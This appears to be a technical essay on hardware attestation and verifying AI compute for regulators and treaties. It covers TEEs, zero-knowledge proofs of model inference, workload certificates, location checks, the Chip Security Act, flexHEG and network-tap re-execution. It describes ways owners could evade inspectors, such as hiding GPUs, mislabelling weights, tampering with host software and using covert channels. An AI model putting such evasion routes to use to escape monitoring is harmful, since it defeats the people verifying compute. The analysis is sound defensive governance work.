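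Even a fairly rare shared flaw can matter more than the number of witnesses. Suppose each weak device has a 10% chance of being under an attacker's control at a given time, compared with 1% for the strong module. If the weak devices fail independently, the chance that all three are corrupt is 0.1³, or 0.1%. Now suppose half of each device's risk comes from one flaw that affects all three. With q as the chance of the shared flaw and p as each device's chance of failing separately when that flaw is absent, the chance that all three are corrupt is

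P = q + (1 − q)p³.

Here q is 5%, and p must be about 5.3% to keep each device's total risk at 10%. P is then about 5%, which is 50 times the risk with independent devices and five times the risk with the strong module. The three devices have a lower risk than the strong module only if the chance of the shared flaw is below about 0.9%.

Dependencies of this kind are easy to miss. Chuang and colleagues found that Intel's older SGX design, which protects a single program, and TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine, both rely on the same Intel component to certify their attestation keys. A verifier who knows only that the designs differ might treat evidence from the two as independent. Buying from different manufacturers may also help less than expected, because the team's physical attack worked against AMD's memory protection too.

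Two signatures also don't corroborate each other if they cover different facts. In a description of their joint attestation service, Intel and NVIDIA say that their technologies establish independent TEEs on the CPU and the GPU. However, an attacker who wants a verifier to accept a corrupt VM has to falsify only the CPU's evidence, and the GPU's report doesn't make that harder.

Extra machines can even make a secret easier to steal. Secret Network, a blockchain for private transactions, kept the same master key in a TEE on every computer that validates its transactions. Chuang and colleagues obtained the key by attacking one of them. If attacking one machine costs $40,000, forging a claim that three such machines must all confirm costs $120,000, but stealing a secret stored on all three still costs $40,000.

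### Evidence that anyone can deliver

Some evidence doesn't depend on the honesty of whoever supplies it. If a stranger gives two prime factors of a large number, anyone can multiply them to check. A zero-knowledge proof makes long calculations checkable in a similar way and can keep some inputs private.

To prove that a language model produced a response, the operator first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. The operator then expresses the model's calculation as equations between polynomials and shows that they hold at randomly chosen points. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at at most d points. If the verifier picks from N points, a false equation passes one check with probability at most d/N. With d = 2²⁰ and N = 2²⁵⁵, the probability is at most 2⁻²³⁵.

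An operating system at level 1 could deliver such a proof, and even a compromised server could not feasibly make a false one. The source, path and signer costs therefore drop out of the formula for this claim. An attacker would have to break the mathematics or, more realistically, find a mistake in the equations or in the program that checks them. The security-level rule doesn't cover this case, because the verifier doesn't need anyone to vouch for the result. A nested token gives weaker protection. Whoever delivers it can't change it, but the component that signed it could still have signed a false claim.

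Proving time is the main obstacle for language models. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports that proving one run of a 13-billion-parameter model took just under 15 minutes on a GPU, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. Running such a model over 2,000 tokens takes about 5 × 10¹³ operations, or roughly half a second on a GPU that performs 10¹⁴ per second. The proof therefore takes up to about 1,800 times as long as the run itself. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports under 25 seconds for GPT-2, which is about a hundredth of the size.

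One run can cover a whole response, because a model that receives the finished text calculates its prediction for every position at once. Even so, a service with a million responses a day would need about 10,000 GPUs running continuously to prove them all at 15 minutes each. Proving 100 randomly chosen responses would take 25 GPU-hours, but the operator would have to commit to all the responses before learning which ones the verifier had chosen.

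The proof also covers less than a TEE can attest. Proof systems usually work with whole numbers, so the proof may apply to a rounded version of the model, whose output differs slightly from that of the version customers use. A proof can link a response to committed weights, but it can't show where the calculation ran, whether someone copied the prompt, or what else the server ran. Those are claims about the state of a machine, and the verifier still needs a trustworthy observer to check them.

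### Endorsers

A chip's certificate chain leads back to its manufacturer. The manufacturer's certificate service may be easier to attack than the chip, because it is run by an ordinary organisation with employees, computers and backups. If the rule covered endorsers such as the manufacturer, it might forbid them from certifying their most secure chips.

However, a chip cannot provide this certification for itself, since a counterfeit could create a key and identify itself as genuine. In the IETF's *DLOAs claim* discussion, one participant similarly argued that a compromised device would misreport its certification level. Another replied that this information sounded more like an endorsement than evidence from the device.

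Endorsers should therefore be outside the rule when they state something that only they can establish, but a verifier still has to include them in the cost of forgery. Suppose it costs $1,000,000 to extract the key from one chip and $20,000,000 to make the certificate service approve false keys. An attacker who needs n fake chips pays

F(n) = min(n × $1,000,000, $20,000,000).

Attacking the chips is cheaper for fewer than 20 fakes, and attacking the certificate service is cheaper for more than 20. This assumes the verifier rejects two machines that present the same chip's identity. Without that check, one extracted key could sign reports for any number of machines, and F would stay at $1,000,000.

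A relying party can reduce its dependence on the service by keeping a list of the chips it has already accepted. Someone who later breaks into the service can certify a new key, but that key won't be on the list. The list protects less if the service can derive the chips' private keys, because an attacker could then impersonate a chip on the list. CENSUS found that the service can derive the key that certifies an Intel processor's attestation key.

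Manufacturers also keep judging which versions are acceptable. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes how the company adds updated components to the trusted computing base after a security problem. Attestation reflects the updates only if everyone involved deploys them. The Intel machines in the *TEE.fail* research had the status "UpToDate", which was correct by Intel's criteria because the company excludes physical attacks. A relying party worried about such attacks would need an endorsement that covers them.

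The rule should apply to an intermediary that signs other endorsers' statements. Researchers argue in an individual IETF draft that a malicious aggregator would break the security of the RATS architecture. An aggregator collects endorsements and reference values from several suppliers so a verifier can get them in one place. If it replaces the suppliers' signatures with its own, an attacker who breaks into it can falsify every supplier's statements. The suppliers could have signed for themselves, so the aggregator should pass on their signatures, as a nested token does.

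### The rule restated

The rule holds up better as a limit on what a signature may take away:

*For a named attacker and a named property of a claim, relying on another component's signature should not make the claim cheaper to falsify than it would be with the best evidence the source could provide itself.*

If F(a, q) is the lowest cost at which attacker a can get a verifier to accept a claim that is false in respect of property q, the condition is

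F(a, q) with the other signature ≥ F(a, q) with the source's own evidence.

Each cost must include everything the component depends on, and the signer may be a group. The rule applies to an endorser only when it replaces a statement that someone else could have signed.

The CPU and GPU from the first table show why both the attacker and the property matter:

| Attacker | Property at stake | Arrangement | Cost of forgery | Does it satisfy the rule? |
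|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | The GPU's firmware hash is correct | The CPU signs the hash for the GPU | $60,000, the same as with the GPU's own signature | Yes |
| Has the server on a workbench | The GPU's firmware hash is correct | The CPU signs the hash for the GPU | $1,000, compared with $1,000,000 | No |
| Has the server on a workbench | The GPU's firmware hash is correct | The CPU's token carries the GPU's signed report | $1,000,000 | Yes |
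| Has the server on a workbench | The GPU is attached to this VM | The CPU signs its own claim about the connection | $1,000 | Yes |

The last arrangement satisfies the rule because no component stronger than the CPU has evidence of the connection, so there is no stronger evidence for the CPU's signature to weaken. The claim is still easy to forge, so a verifier has to compare the effort of forging it with what an attacker would gain.

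## Can an outside inspector rely on these claims when the operator is the suspect?

Hardware attestation can establish much less for an inspector who suspects the machine's owner than for a cloud customer. It can still show that a genuine chip started approved software, as long as the inspector trusts the manufacturer and the owner hasn't tampered with the chip. But it doesn't show what the owner's other machines did, and many claims about a workload come from the owner.

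The inspector might be a regulator enforcing a law or a state checking that a treaty partner complies. Unlike the company that withheld its decryption key in the earlier example, an inspector usually has nothing to withhold, because the owner already has the weights. A failed check therefore has to lead to another consequence, such as a fine, a search of the building or the end of the agreement.

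The owner also controls more than cloud customers usually worry about. It may have written the software on both sides of a confidential VM's boundary. The data centre's guards work for the owner, so the physical attacks that CPU manufacturers exclude from their threat models become a central concern. If the owner is a state, it may be able to order a manufacturer in its territory to certify false keys. A Chinese inspector at an American laboratory might therefore reject the same NVIDIA certificates that an American regulator might reasonably accept at a foreign data centre.

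Finally, an inspector needs to know about every machine, whereas a customer needs to check only the one that handles its data. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, whose owner hides 1% of the computing power. The other 9,900 GPUs could all produce genuine attestations while the hidden 100 perform 10¹⁷ operations per second. At that rate, the hidden GPUs would reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

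### Workload certificates

In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) outline a way to attest what a whole cluster did, using a workload certificate, which is a signed record of how the cluster produced a model or an output. For example, the certificate might record that a model came from certain code and training data.

The proposal depends on secure boot, which prevents a chip from running system software that lacks an approved signature. System software here means the firmware and operating system of the whole machine, so the owner could not start an unmonitored VM beside a monitored one without going through it. The manufacturer normally decides which software to approve, but Baker and colleagues suggest that an inspector might take over this role. The process would then work as follows:

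1. The owner loads a workload and declares whether it is training or inference. The owner also declares which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights, the training data and users' data.
2. The system software examines the code and the data during the run to check the declaration.
3. It tests whether the model has the required properties, for example by running a safety evaluation. Alternatively, it logs the data so that the inspector can run tests later.
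4. It signs the certificate with a private key in the chip that the owner cannot read or overwrite.

The owner might not want to show the inspector its data, and the inspector might not want to show the owner its tests. Baker and colleagues suggest running the tests in a TEE or on a separate cluster that both sides help to secure, and releasing only a result such as "pass".

The system software can hash a region of memory without the owner's help, but the hash doesn't show whether the region holds weights. An owner could label a prohibited model's weights as users' data or hide them in output that looks harmless. The system software therefore has to check how the workload uses the data. During training, for instance, chips repeatedly pool their results to update the weights, so data that plays no part in this is probably not the model being trained. An owner could write code to disguise these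 patterns, and Baker and colleagues list reliable detection as an unsolved problem.

| Fact in the certificate | Source | Dependence on the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Which system software ran | The chip's check at start-up | None, if secure boot works |
| Hashes of code and data in memory | The system software | None, if the system software is sound |
| Which data are the weights | The owner's declaration, compared with the workload's behaviour | The owner's word, until a reliable check exists |
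| Whether the work was training or inference | The same | The same |
| The result of a safety evaluation | A test by the system software or in a TEE | The owner identifies the model to test |
| Where the data came from and what customers use the model for | The owner | The owner's word |

The owner could also hide a certificate. To prevent this, a chip could keep a count of the certificates it has made and sign the count with a fresh nonce. Or the inspector could add up the computing time. Suppose an owner has 1,000 GPUs and says they ran for all 30 days of a month, which is 720,000 GPU-hours. If the certificates account for only 700,000, the owner has to explain the other 20,000. This check works only if the inspector knows how many GPUs the owner has.

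A third option is offline licensing, in which chips lose some of their functions unless they regularly send their certificates and receive a confirmation, which the inspector can withhold. But whoever issues the confirmations could also disable another country's computers, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

An owner could mix monitored chips with unmonitored ones, or use a malicious CPU to send unlogged instructions to a monitored GPU. To prevent this, each chip would have to check that its neighbours run the required software, which is the composite attestation problem at cluster scale.

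The security-level rule permits a chip's key to sign for the system software, so the signing arrangement is sound. The weakness is the chip, which the suspect owns. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Firmware updates can fix some flaws, but flaws in silicon are usually permanent. At $30,000 each, replacing four million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre GPUs NVIDIA shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion.

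The chips don't have to be tamper-proof if tampering leaves traces that inspectors can look for on a random sample. Even so, Baker and colleagues expect that without a major effort, on-chip checks will have flaws that owners can exploit. A limited version of workload certificates exists as open-source software, but the comprehensive version is only an outline.

### Location checks and fleet monitoring

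A regulator enforcing export controls may have a simpler question, which is whether a chip is still in the country to which the exporter sent it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 mechanisms, describes how to check this by timing. A server in a known place sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes time t, the chip's distance d satisfies

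d ≤ ct/2,

where c is about 300,000 kilometres per second. Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply in 4 milliseconds. The chip is then within 600 kilometres and cannot be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away. Time spent on signing or on slow connections makes the limit less precise but never makes a distant chip look close.

Host software on the owner's machine would normally relay the messages. It can delay or block a reply, but it can't forge the chip's signature. The result therefore depends mainly on the chip's key staying secret, since anyone who extracted it could answer from another location. Ansari reports an estimate that setting up and maintaining the system, with several dozen servers, would cost less than $1 million over several years.

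NVIDIA's fleet-monitoring software relies more on the host. In December 2025, NVIDIA introduced it as an optional agent that customers install on their own servers and that sends readings to a portal NVIDIA hosts. A year later, NVIDIA announced that neoclouds (companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States would have to use the software, now called Fleet Intelligence. It can track the location of processors for US government audits, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

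An agent on the host gets readings such as temperature, power use and activity through the GPU driver. Unless the GPU signs these readings, an owner who controls the driver or operating system can change them. The owner can also leave a server off the agent's list of GPUs. Running the agent in a confidential VM would help only if the inspector also checked the VM's measurements.

The strength of a location report depends on how the software obtained it. A timed reply signed by the GPU is good evidence even if the owner controls the host. If the software infers the location from the server's network address, or an administrator types it in, the auditor has to trust the owner. So the auditor needs to know which method produced each report, and needs a separate list of exported chips to notice any that never reply.

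### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). In early December 2026, Eastland reported that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill with minimal changes. The act was not yet law because Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

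The Chip Security Act may not require any hardware attestation. The committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism has to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion, as far as practicable, but it can consist of software, firmware, hardware or physical security. Periodic audits at the approved destination would qualify.

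News reports describe this requirement differently. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, based on a press release from supporters, describes location verification as mandatory. ZDNet Korea reports that the bill does not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, and accepts some existing security practices. The text Rehman quotes supports ZDNet Korea's account.

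Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options under the act: facility inspections, company attestations and location signals. A company attestation is a statement by a company, without a chip's signature. If the Commerce Department chose company attestations, it would depend on the word of the companies it was checking.

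The industry disputed whether stronger checks were possible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the act, later said that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America notes that he had nothing in writing and that NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment. NVIDIA's later decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes his account more plausible, but it doesn't show that the software would still work if an owner tampered with it.

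Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the word "periodic" would allow inspections on a predictable schedule. An owner could then remove incriminating equipment before inspectors arrived. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for this reason. Location challenges at unpredictable times would make it harder to move chips between checks.

Even a perfect location check would not show who was using a chip, because a Chinese company could rent GPUs in an approved data centre. Eastland reports that a separate bill, the AI Overwatch Act, includes provisions against such remote access.

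### The dispute over TEEs

Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem with using TEEs to govern AI is that a chip's design and manufacture are hard to audit. Letting an auditor into the factory would help the auditor, but everyone else would then have to trust the auditor.

She is nevertheless optimistic, partly because companies already have commercial reasons to build much of what an inspector needs. An inspector could run almost the same check that WhatsApp runs before it sends messages to Meta's servers, and could confirm, without reading anyone's conversations, that the service applies its safety filters. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra are producing open designs for roots of trust, which she sees as the start of more transparent hardware.

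Commercial demand is a weaker argument when the suspect is a state because, as Gloria Z acknowledges, a company gains little by making its product withstand such an extreme adversary. She also finds no settled solution for confirming that an owner has declared all its computing or for avoiding dependence on the manufacturers' keys.

Ansari sees a narrower role for TEEs, in bounded tasks on a single GPU, such as confirming the result of one safety evaluation. Ansari's main reason, taken from an earlier paper, is that confidential computing does not support work across several GPUs. That is out of date, since the Blackwell tests described earlier ran training on eight GPUs in confidential mode. However, those eight GPUs were in one server, while the largest training runs use thousands across many servers, so Ansari's conclusion about full training runs is still reasonable.

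The SL5 standard treats an attacker, rather than the owner, as the suspect. SL5 is the highest of five security levels that RAND proposed for protecting AI models, and is meant to withstand the most capable states. The standard requires accelerators to support attestation that does not depend on trusting the host. An NVIDIA GPU's signed report meets only part of this requirement, because the verifier still has to trust the driver with the session keys and trust the VM's software to identify the GPU in use. The requirement would protect an honest owner whose host software an attacker had taken over. It would also help an inspector, because the evidence would no longer depend on the host, but it would not stop an owner from attacking the accelerator itself.

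In the MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya argues that rival states should largely give up on finding a complex chip they can both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can hide a malicious change by altering the chemical treatment of parts of a chip, without adding or moving any circuits. Such a change is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

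Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about who might cheat. A regulator that trusts the manufacturer and mainly fears dishonest software can learn a lot from a TEE. Two rival states cannot rely on TEEs alone, because at least one of them will probably distrust the manufacturer, and each will have physical control of its own machines. Baker and colleagues would use on-chip checks as one of six largely independent layers of verification, alongside network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.

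### FlexHEG's interlock

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) would put a separate security processor between the accelerator and the rest of the machine. Ansari describes a version in which this processor monitors all instructions and data entering or leaving the AI chip. It can count operations, hash training data and sign records of both. It also acts as an interlock, able to hold back data or stop the work if the owner breaks a rule. A sealed enclosure protects the processor. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its secrets and can permanently disable itself by blowing tiny fuses.

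The security processor would observe the instructions as they arrived instead of relying on the GPU driver to report them, so even a malicious driver could not falsify that record. But, like the system software in a workload certificate, the processor would still need outside information about what the data represented.

The amount of data is a serious obstacle. Baker and colleagues explain that an accelerator exchanges data with its memory and with neighbouring chips at terabytes per second, over connections that are very difficult to modify. A tap on the links between servers would handle only about 100 gigabytes per second, but it would capture less of the work. Even at that speed, the data would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the device would have to sample the data or analyse it immediately.

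Confidential computing can also interfere with such taps, because its encryption hides data from the inspector's device as well as from the operator. Baker and colleagues suggest disclosing the keys to chips that the owner supervises, or turning confidential computing off during normal operation. An inspector may therefore have to choose between evidence from a TEE and evidence from a tap on the same machine.

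### External capture and re-execution

Cankaya's design leaves the accelerators unchanged and treats them as untrusted. It records the traffic entering and leaving a group of machines, then repeats a sample of the work:

1. Inspectors install a tap on the ordinary network link of a group of perhaps a few hundred accelerators. Guards, cameras and sensors check that no data leaves by another route.
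2. The tap hashes the traffic and sends the hashes to the owner and the inspector. The owner keeps the traffic and lists which hashes belong to which requests.
3. The inspector later chooses some of the hashes at random. The owner supplies the matching data to an isolated set of computers inside the data centre.
4. At least three systems, trusted respectively by the owner, the inspector and a third party, run the model again and compare the output with the recorded traffic.
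5. If the systems agree, they release the result. The inspector learns whether the work complied with the rules but does not see the data.

To repeat the calculation exactly, the systems need the model's weights, the type of GPU, the software versions, how the owner divided the work between chips, and the number of requests processed together. The owner supplies all this information, but the inspector doesn't have to take it on trust. If the owner supplies the wrong weights, the new output should differ from the recorded one. Cankaya argues that these details are enough to reproduce even the rounding errors, and has demonstrated the method on a model with four billion parameters.

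The inspector can also use a fast computer that it doesn't fully trust. A small, simple device sends this computer the inputs but withholds the output that the owner claimed, so the computer can match that output only by doing the calculation.

Random sampling keeps the work manageable. If a fraction p of the records is false and the inspector checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

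P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,000 at random gives a 95% chance of detection, whether the owner has a million records or a billion. An owner might still put a large violation into a few records, so each record's chance of being checked should be proportional to the computing it represents. Cankaya expects cheating to be unattractive when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. A mismatch can also come from a technical fault, so the two sides would need an agreed way to investigate before either accused the other.

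| | FlexHEG | External capture and re-execution |
|---|---|---|
| Observes directly | Instructions and data entering or leaving the accelerator | Network traffic entering or leaving a group of machines |
| Must still be told | What the data represents and what the program is meant to do | Weights, settings and a list of requests, which re-execution can test |
| Cost | Unknown, including the effect on speed | A target of less than 10% of the monitored hardware's cost, ideally less than 1%; not an estimate |
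| Readiness | Needs research; strong physical protection could take several years | Many parts are on sale, but nobody has built and tested the complete system |

Stock exchanges already use network taps, and one installation in Frankfurt has 60 devices that record and timestamp traffic. A treaty would need a tap that also removes hidden signals, but nobody has yet built one with the fixed circuits Cankaya recommends. Monitoring training would be harder than monitoring inference, because the inspector would have to enclose a much larger group of machines or tap their fastest connections.

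The design also depends on closing other routes out of the building, such as radio signals and power lines. Cankaya considers it realistic to limit these hidden channels to less than a kilobit per second, but not to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. But the same channel could carry 125 characters every second, enough for an owner to get answers from a model that the inspector never sees.
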